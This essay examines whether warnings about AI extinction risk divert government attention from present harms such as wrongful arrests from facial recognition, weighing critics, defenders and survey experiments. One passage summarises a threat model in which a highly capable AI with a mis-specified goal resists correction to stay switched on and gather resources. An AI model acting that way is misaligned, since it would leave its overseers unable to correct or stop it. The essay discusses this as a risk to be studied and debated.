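# Does Talk of AI Extinction Risk Distract Governments from Present AI Harms?

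## Present harms, existential risk and the claim of distraction

The distraction claim is that talk of AI destroying humanity reduces the attention, money or law that governments devote to harms from AI systems already in use. Many of its proponents work in AI ethics, which studies matters such as bias, labour conditions and accountability. The claim became prominent in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction. Opponents answer that governments can deal with both, and that alarm about the future may even make officials take AI's other problems more seriously. The dispute remains unsettled, and _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (2026) restates the critics' case that talk of catastrophe pushes aside questions about surveillance, labour and who profits.

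### The harms and the systems behind them

Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. His lawsuit alleges that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him only by a facial recognition match, and that the police department's own policy treats a match only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), but no court has yet found the detective liable.

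There are other cases like his. Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* (2026) that Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail after a facial recognition lead, and that police acknowledged errors after bank records helped clear her. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Present harms are those caused by AI systems already in use. Besides wrongful arrest, they include discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the exploitation of workers and decisions for which nobody is held accountable.

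Existential risk is a term from philosophy. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied it to anything that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could permanently ruin most of what that life might have become. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, even with survivors. Applied to AI, then, it means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In practice people mostly argue about extinction, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.)

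Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to such an outcome. One is accident or misuse, such as a small group getting a model's help to make a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than anything in nature. As a partial precedent, researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system meant for finding medicines could also propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. The other is that a very capable system may end up pursuing the wrong goal, because developers struggle to specify exactly what they want. Whatever its goal, staying switched on and gathering resources will help the system achieve it, so it will resist people's attempts to correct it. If by then it is far more intelligent than they are, they will fail to stop it. Neither catastrophe has happened, so neither has a court file like the one Osorio can point to.

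Most warnings of this sort concern frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines this as models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard in 2023 qualified then but would not now. The definition excludes narrow systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

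A face-matching program is narrow in the same sense. A law that applied only to frontier developers would not have helped Osorio, however strict it was, and banning arrests based on an uncorroborated match would not reduce the risk from an engineered pathogen. The two problems overlap somewhat, since frontier models also cause present harms. In *GPT-4*, its announcement of a 2023 model, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's outputs can have various biases. Separate names for the rules are still useful. A frontier-safety measure targets severe risks from frontier AI, for instance by requiring developers to test models or report incidents. A present-harm provision targets harms from systems in use, for instance by placing duties on employers who screen job applicants with AI.

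Many people divide concerns about AI into "near-term" and "long-term" risks, or into "ethics" and "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticise all four labels. Bias will persist for the foreseeable future, so it is hardly near-term, while problems of controlling AI could do significant damage within a decade. Someone whom the police wrongly arrest because of a computer error could reasonably call that a safety problem. Bristow and colleagues also find that the supposed camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies.

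### From 2016 to the spring of 2023

This worry predates ChatGPT. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, complained that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already deployed. They had helped to run four workshops behind a White House report on AI, and had noticed that the field had no agreed way to assess such systems' effects on people over time. Their examples included risk scores used by many judges, which the news organisation ProPublica had found wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Another was software used in Chicago to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made the police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime.

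They wanted researchers to study social effects and funders to pay for the work. Unlike the later critics, they did not accuse any company of frightening legislators. They also observed that even the many researchers who rejected the idea of runaway machine intelligence supported putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. This complicates the simple version of the distraction claim, because those researchers overlooked present harms without being distracted by extinction risk.

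By 2020 the complaint was familiar in universities. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars that summer, some of whom thought the dominant stories about AI, including those about machines taking over, distract the public from what the technology can currently do. The study recorded experts' beliefs about these stories but did not measure the stories' effect on anyone.

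Over eleven weeks in 2023, the argument moved to governments. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023). The model scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter raised loss of control over civilisation, but also propaganda and lost jobs, and it demanded liability for harm caused by AI.

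On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, had left Google (SiliconANGLE, *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks*, 2023). Hinton told the BBC that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people (*AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*). He did not want development to stop, but he thought governments should make sure that developers gave a lot of thought to preventing AI from "going rogue".

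The last of the four events came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

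Critics had already objected that the pause letter gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded the damage the industry was doing. Neither organisation denied that damage. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its concerns and describes the challenges as "not mutually exclusive". The Center for AI Safety likewise wrote that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. I doubt this reassured many critics, and it does not really answer their objection, because a campaigner can care sincerely about bias and still draw all the media attention to extinction.

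### Two claims in one

The distraction claim combines two factual claims. The first, amplification, is that AI developers made officials feel more urgency about future catastrophe. The second, displacement, is that this urgency led officials to do less about present harms than they otherwise would have.

The claim that developers amplify alarm about extinction and the claim that such alarm displaces work on present harms can each be true without the other. Suppose three chief executives frighten a minister, who sets up a frontier-testing office with new money and still signs the hiring-discrimination rules her department had already planned. Developers amplified her alarm, but it displaced nothing. Now suppose she never meets an executive. She reads an interview with a retired scientist, becomes alarmed, and moves the civil servants drafting the hiring rules on to rogue AI. If the rules never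 appear as a result, her alarm has displaced them, though developers had no part in raising it.

The events of 2023 provide uneven evidence of amplification. Three company heads signed the extinction statement, which is decent evidence that developers tried to raise the alarm, but not that officials listened. The pause letter is much weaker evidence. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it with outside experts and the heads of several non-profits. They demanded that the laboratories stop and complained about "unelected tech leaders". The industry was also divided. Swoboda and colleagues count Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who wanted full attention on current problems.

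Swoboda and colleagues analyse the claim in a similar way. They list four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for it. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The evidence for causation is often weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. They judge the claim "largely unsupported", partly because attention to one issue does not always reduce attention to another, but they allow that some distraction could occur.

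Surveys of the public cannot settle whether talk of extinction risk distracts governments from present AI harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that treats the question as contested, distinguishes the distraction of individuals from effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. Those effects remain an open question.

Calling talk of extinction risk a "distraction" also implies that the neglected work mattered more. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to differing views of how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will count every committee hour spent on it as wasted, while someone who puts it at one in ten may regret taking an hour from hiring rules but still think it justified. Whether the talk displaced work on present harms is a separate question, on which the two could in principle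 agree.

### Four tests for a policy

Four questions help to find out what happened in a particular hearing, summit or law:

1. What did officials hear and discuss?
2. What does the text cover?
3. How binding and how well funded is each part?
4. Which parts did officials enforce, delay or repeal?

Witness lists, agendas and transcripts show what officials heard. They are mainly evidence of amplification, and weak evidence even of that, because a senator can spend a morning hearing about extinction and then go back to drafting a bill on deepfakes.

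Counting the clauses a law devotes to each kind of harm is easy, but the count can mislead. A statute might have ten clauses on discrimination that only encourage agencies to publish guidance, and one that fines frontier developers for hiding test results. Present harms would get ten times as many clauses, but only the clause on developers would be enforceable. Another statute might do the reverse, combining an enforceable ban on biased scoring with voluntary promises about testing. Funding for enforcement matters too, because a ban without inspectors depends on victims finding out and suing.

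Governments can also change policies after signing them. A rule protects nobody while it is postponed, and a later government may repeal part of a policy and keep the rest. The date of each change and the stated reason for it matter as much as the change itself.

### The counterfactual problem

All four tests describe what officials did. Displacement depends on what they would have done otherwise, and nobody can observe that.

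The text of a law can't show whether extinction warnings distracted the legislators who passed it. Suppose a parliament passes an AI act with three provisions on present harms (audits of hiring software, a right to appeal automated benefit decisions, and a limit on police face matching) and two on frontier safety. A defender of the warnings might count three against two and conclude that nothing distracted the members. But if the committee had not spent the spring on rogue AI, it might have passed five present-harm provisions, in which case the warnings prevented two. Or parliament might not have legislated on AI at all that year without the warnings, in which case they led to all three.

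Displacement is P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is what officials would have done about present harms without the urgency and P₁ is what they did. It is 2 in the first story and −3 in the second. Researchers can find P₁ in the public record, but they always have to infer P₀.

This limits one of Swoboda and colleagues' arguments. They cite American measures on bias, fraud and deepfakes as evidence against the claim of distraction. The measures show that governments did not drop present harms altogether, but not whether there would have been more or stronger measures without the warnings.

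A drop in the number of present-harm rules does not prove displacement either. Suppose the invented parliament's first draft contained five provisions and the final act contained three. The members may have run out of time because of the extinction hearings. Or employers and software vendors may have lobbied against the other two provisions, or a new government may have taken office promising to cut regulation. If those pressures would have removed the two provisions anyway, P₀ is also three and displacement is zero.

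Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence about timing and motive, such as drafts from before the alarm about extinction, amendments, the reasons officials gave, and the names of those who asked for the cuts. When a government weakens both frontier-safety measures and present-harm provisions, a general push to deregulate explains the pattern better than displacement does. When it weakens only the present-harm provisions, displacement becomes somewhat more plausible, but lobbying alone could produce the same result. Present-harm provisions often apply to thousands of employers, banks and public agencies that can complain to their representatives, while frontier-safety measures apply to a few developers.

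## The argument that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Critics describe several ways alarm about extinction could draw officials' attention away from present harms. Most of the main texts date from 2023 to 2025, and their arguments are more specific than a general charge of "distraction".

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender made this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in the February 2024 issue of Scientific American. The harms they cite include deepfake pornography, management software that cheats workers of wages, and the badly paid, often traumatic labour of labelling data to keep chatbots from producing toxic text. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing unsound research that leads regulators to focus on imaginary scenarios. Their examples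 are a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output, and OpenAI's reports on the model, which outsiders could not check because the company would not describe its training data. They want policymakers to rely on research on people hurt by automated decisions.

Some of these arguments are now dated. Hanna and Bender deny that language models can reason, which is very hard to maintain about the models of 2026. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the extinction thesis a distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few firms, and he relies even more on what AI could not yet do, such as improve itself without human direction. But the distraction claim does not depend on AI being weak, because even a sound warning could take up time that a committee had set aside for a present harm such as wage theft.

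### Limited attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority must draw effort away from privacy, biased decisions and AI's effects on workers. They reason that a government can pass only so many laws in a year, that funders and academics have limits too, and that public debate tends to settle on a few subjects because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Ryan Calo, who co-wrote the 2016 complaint about AI research, made a similar point in Undark in 2023, writing that society can in theory attend to everything, but that the signatories of the extinction statement had themselves used the word "priority".

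Jecker, Atuire and colleagues add in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that a biased algorithm or a privacy breach seems minor compared with human extinction, so people may care less about it even if they have time to think about both. Hoes and Gilardi have tested for this contrast effect in experiments.

Whether extinction warnings take time from present harms depends on whether the total time for AI is fixed. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, all on present harms, and then its members read the extinction statement. If they can still hold only ten and devote four to rogue AI, present harms lose four hearings. But alarm might also lead the chair to double the programme, with six hearings on rogue AI and fourteen on present harms. A critic could then correctly say that the share of hearings on present harms had fallen from 100 to 70 per cent, and a defender could correctly say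 that there were four more of them. The number of hearings is the better measure of displacement.

Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that giving priority to known harms does not impair work on existential risk. This can't be right as a point about time, because if attention is finite, an hour spent on hiring software can't also be spent on engineered pathogens. Their better argument is that work on present problems also protects against remote ones. For instance, teaching people to resist chatbot scams should help against a more capable manipulator. That is plausible for manipulation, but much less so for a pathogen that a small group designs with a model's help. They oppose ranking AI extinction risk alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they do not want research on it to stop, and they accept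 that the subject may draw policymakers to AI safety.

### Who counts as an expert

The danger a government focuses on affects whom it consults. A minister worried about a machine more intelligent than its makers would most obviously consult the makers, while one worried about biased parole scores might also want to hear from defendants, lawyers and sociologists. In a June 2023 editorial quoted by Bristow and colleagues, *Nature* complained that talk of doomsday let a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate.

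In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker directs the complaint at people in the technology industry. Most of them, she observes, need not worry that a sexist or racist algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. She adds that they have a financial interest in AI and no formal training in ethics. Her group's paper cites a Stanford analysis of the scholarly literature on AI ethics, which found that industry authors produced 71 per cent more publications than academics between 2014 and 2022. That period ends before the warnings of 2023, so the warnings cannot have caused the difference. If anything, the figure suggests that the industry already had the standing that critics think extinction talk gave it.

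Meredith Whittaker objects that people heeded some warnings about AI and not others. Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, organised Google staff against a military drone contract and left the company in 2019 (she says it forced her out, and Google says she chose to go). In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she complains that Geoffrey Hinton did not support colleagues who had earlier taken risks to challenge Google. One was Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, according to the magazine, for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that harms to black people, disabled people and precarious workers may well be existential for them.

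Swoboda and colleagues criticise the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini for not clearly separating lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence when she objects to the focus on existential risk. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to classify risks. But Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023) that biased systems endanger marginalised people in particular. Someone who shares that view has a reason to resist reserving the word "existential" for the death of everybody.

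*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" came to mean only preventing catastrophes from future systems. Specialists in current harms would drop out of political deliberation about safety, even if no one intended to exclude them. Researchers working on today's models would have to show that their work reduced the risk of some later catastrophe. Developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

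### Laws aimed at future models

Critics also fear that officials will regulate hypothetical machines instead of the companies and agencies that use AI today. Hanna and Bender call the promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 "toothless" and too concerned with theoretical apocalypse. Calo predicted in Undark that action against extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. These would cost the industry far less than reversing the damage AI was doing to jobs, equality and the environment. His prediction is useful because binding and expensive frontier-safety measures would count against it.

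The conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this suspicion some support. He signed the extinction statement at about the time he was warning that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. Tech Policy Press noted that the proposed European rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, all present concerns. An executive can consistently want one law and oppose another, but Altman's warning is more telling than his signature alone because it shows which kind of rule he was prepared to fight.

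Besides distracting governments, rules aimed at extinction risk could themselves worsen present harms. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing models and training data. Such limits make sense to someone who fears an autonomous AI spreading through networks, but they could make it harder to inspect models for bias or to stop a few companies from monopolising the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters "much worse", for example by increasing inequality.

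A later Noema essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says that political attention in several jurisdictions is turning to speculative systems. It cites the EU's AI Act as an example, but concedes that the act also tries to regulate present harms and devotes only a section to risks from general models. Because the act addresses both, it is weak evidence that concern about speculative systems draws attention from present harms.

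### Blame and advertising

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

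Their point is about responsibility. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man jailed after a facial recognition match, could sue a detective. If newspapers had reported only that an algorithm accused the wrong man, readers might have asked what was wrong with the algorithm and not what the detective did. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks people like Altman shift responsibility in a similar way, by moving it into the future. They "position accountability right out into the future", she says in a passage the institute quotes.

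Warnings of extinction need not excuse companies, though. In the usual account of rogue AI, developers build a system they can't control and release it anyway, which is a serious accusation against them. The pause letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI. A warning shifts blame away from companies only if it presents AI as a force of nature rather than as a product they made.

Extinction warnings may also help sell AI. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote in Undark, since a technology that could end the human species must be extremely powerful, and a business that does without it must be falling behind. Bristow and colleagues add that such talk helps with recruitment, because it makes the work sound momentous, and that media companies profit as well. According to Schneier on Security (2023), many of the researchers who issue warnings continue to develop AI at full speed.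 None of this requires bad faith. Calo believes most of the signatories were sincere, and an engineer may take a job because it seems important, whatever the recruiter privately thinks. But the warnings backfire as advertising if the audience pays more attention to the danger than to how powerful the technology is.

### Swoboda and colleagues' objections

Swoboda and colleagues condense this literature into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk affects investment, executives' influence, public debate and legislation in the ways they list, and that the executives use their influence to advocate self-regulation. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

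They reject each of the effects claimed in the first premise. On investment, they make a good objection, that ChatGPT explains the boom more simply. On executives, they reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too, and that technology executives owe their prominence to existing wealth and power. They add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played their risks down. This is a fair challenge to the claim that extinction talk created the executives' influence, but a list of signatories is weak evidence of who later gained access to ministers. The premise is also easier to attack than what some critics wrote. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accuse the executives of proposing regulation that would cement their own power, not of wanting self-regulation. Evidence about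 self-regulation does not rebut this charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules or regulators to serve its own interests.

Swoboda and colleagues cite two episodes from 2024 on the framing of debate. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Both episodes are weak evidence. Pichai was responding to public embarrassment over a product, and a company can do that while telling legislators to worry about the future. A company might well benefit from general talk of distant danger while suppressing specific complaints about its own models. Swoboda and colleagues make a better argument that frightening people about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation,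 because frightened people tend to want more of it.

On legislation, those who reject the distraction argument rely mainly on California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and on Biden's executive order, which covered bias and fraud. Newsom's veto shows that a politician can resist warnings about extinction. But one of his reasons was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, which is close to what critics of extinction warnings had been saying. He may have agreed with them, and if so, the veto shows that their argument could persuade a governor, but it doesn't show that their worry was unfounded. One state and one executive order are also a small sample.

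Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They cite data collected by Erich Grunewald to argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and they argue that concern about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They concede that there may be a trade-off, since someone worried about bias might put effort into cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. The premise as they word it is also stronger than critics need. Critics need only claim that the effects make distraction more likely, and showing that the effects do not always distract doesn't refute that claim. The two premises also leave out the contrast effect that Jecker and colleagues describe, which could occur even if no executive testified and no politician changed a bill.

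Their co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and therefore has a stake in the answer. That is a reason to check the examples, as above, but not to dismiss the reasoning. Critics have comparable ties. For example, Agüera y Arcas, the second author of the *Noema* essay on limited attention, is a vice president at Google.

### The reply to *Nature* and the size of the risk

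Within weeks, Price and Connelly (2023) published a philosophical reply to the *Nature* editorial, *Nature and the Machines*, which Huw Price developed alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The later title summarizes the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals on its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual rate at about one in 100.

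An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price wants a far stricter standard. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit. The burden of proof therefore falls mostly on those who want to set the risk aside, and they must be extremely sure they are right. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise for such certainty, given how many leading researchers disagreed with them. He also objects to the editors' attack on motives. They had compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the image of an all-powerful machine suited technology firms.

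Richards and colleagues see this reasoning as a new version of Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it prudent to believe in God. They argue that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, any risk of it above zero outweighs everything else, which would justify bombing data centres. Price accepts that tiny probabilities cause problems but replies that the ones experts give for AI are "very far from tiny". His principle also does not require treating extinction as infinitely bad. Counting only people now alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a one-in-100 chance amounts to 80 million.

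Much therefore depends on how likely extinction is, which Bristow and colleagues see as a root of the disagreement, and on how soon it could happen. Lazar and colleagues do not rule out a rogue AI. They tell the signatories that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres, but that if the danger depends on another scientific breakthrough, more urgent harms should come first. This argument leaves out a danger that is some years away but takes years to prepare for. Price cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions about a technology now can severely limit later choices. In 2025, Brookings advised policymakers to devote most of their effort to urgent risks without dismissing existential ones. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also want both addressed, and argue that fixing current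 problems could help prevent extinction.

Price's principle is a strong objection to the editors' dismissal of the risk. It is a much weaker objection to their complaint that executives dominate the debate, because that complaint could be justified even if the executives were right about the danger. Price sensibly recommends a joined-up approach so that specialists do not waste resources, but this isn't evidence that governments followed his advice.

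### Executives who made the same argument

Some executives used the word "distraction" themselves. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debating a takeover by superintelligent machines "an absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*). He considered the real risks to be armies of fake accounts that make an opinion look like a consensus, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. He wanted social media companies to verify that users are human and saw "real room for regulation".

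Nick Clegg of Meta was more dismissive. In July he said that many of the warnings concerned models that did not exist (Fortune, 2023). By November he was comparing the alarm to past moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle, and warning against premature regulation (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). At the Bletchley Park summit that month, he and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, pressed the optimistic case "in force", according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

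AI companies probably differed in whether they gained from fear of extinction, so these executives need not have been arguing against their own interests. Meta had released its Llama 2 model openly in July 2023, and strict limits on publishing models would have threatened that strategy. OpenAI kept its models closed, so the same limits would have hampered it less than its competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told an interviewer that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open-source models, though he declined to speak about Altman specifically. Cohere sold to corporate customers, and Gomez's examples of real risk mostly concerned social networks and consumer chatbots, which may be a coincidence.

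The charge therefore has to be narrower. Fear of extinction can help companies that keep their models closed and can afford to comply with safety rules, while ridicule of it can help companies that publish their models or want little regulation. Hinton fits neither group. Hogg reports that Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is evidence against the idea that the warnings were simply a commercial campaign, though it doesn't show that he was right.

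A commercial motive therefore cannot settle who is right. Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because OpenAI might profit from it should discount Clegg's reassurance just as much.

People can agree that extinction is a distraction without wanting to act on present harms. Hanna and Bender want regulators to turn their attention to wage theft, biased policing and the treatment of data workers. But according to Hogg, Clegg also played down fears that AI would take jobs or manipulate people, and wanted governments to be in less of a hurry to regulate.

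## Whether extinction warnings lower concern about present harms

Researchers can show extinction warnings to some people and not to others, then ask everyone how they rate harms such as bias and job losses. This is a fairly direct test of the contrast effect, in which present harms seem minor beside extinction, but a much less direct test of how ministers spend their working time.

### Three experiments with headlines

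Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran this test three times on a total of 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. One group read five news headlines, each with the story's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

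Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. Study 1 measured capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so Study 2 asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose their predictions afterwards to fit the results.

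The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards to account for testing many hypotheses. Study 2 tested 27, so without the adjustment one or two would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, even if every true effect were zero.

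| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.005) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.005) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause present harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
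| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Most of the effects on present harms are also positive, though only the one in Study 1 clearly differs from zero. If anything, the headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of present harm too, perhaps because a frightening story about a technology lowers people's opinion of it in general.

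The exception is the rated impact of present harms, which fell by 0.42 points out of ten in Study 2. A contrast effect would be expected to lower this rating. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is hardly different from 0.049, so narrowly missing the 0.05 threshold is a poor reason to ignore the result. A better reason is that the fall did not recur in Study 3, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points.

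Still, the two estimates are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance alone would usually produce. Differences between the studies might explain the gap. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Even the control groups rated existential outcomes, so the questionnaire may have prompted some of the comparison that the headlines were meant to prompt, especially in Study 3. Chance could also explain the gap, since Study 2 tested so many hypotheses. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

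In Study 3, participants generally rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this means the loss of humanity would be about as significant as biased decisions or misinformation, which is a strange result. Participants may have scored almost everything near the top of the scale, or found it hard to set aside how unlikely extinction seemed to them. Either way, the impact ratings are only a rough way to detect contrast.

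### What the null result leaves open

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes adds only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Both statements are fair, but neither means the effect is zero.

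The Study 3 figures for impact imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The data fit a small fall in concern about as well as no change, and they also fit a moderate rise. If the existential headlines lowered the rating by 0.1, a study this precise would fail to detect the fall about nine times in ten. But Study 3 does make a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely, at least for Americans who answer the questions in that format.

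A one-time fall of 0.1 out of ten would hardly matter, but an official may hear the same warnings from the same executives for years. The effect might accumulate with repetition, or it might fade as the warnings become familiar. The experiment can't show which, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Many people in the control group must also have come across such warnings already, since the extinction statement was eight months old by February 2024. If the coverage of 2023 had changed everyone's priorities, it would have changed the control group's too, and the experiment would have measured only the effect of five more headlines.

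Participants can also rate both extinction and discrimination highly, but a committee with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments are therefore good evidence that extinction warnings don't make the public much less concerned about present harms, but very little evidence about whether the warnings take up time that governments would otherwise spend on those harms.

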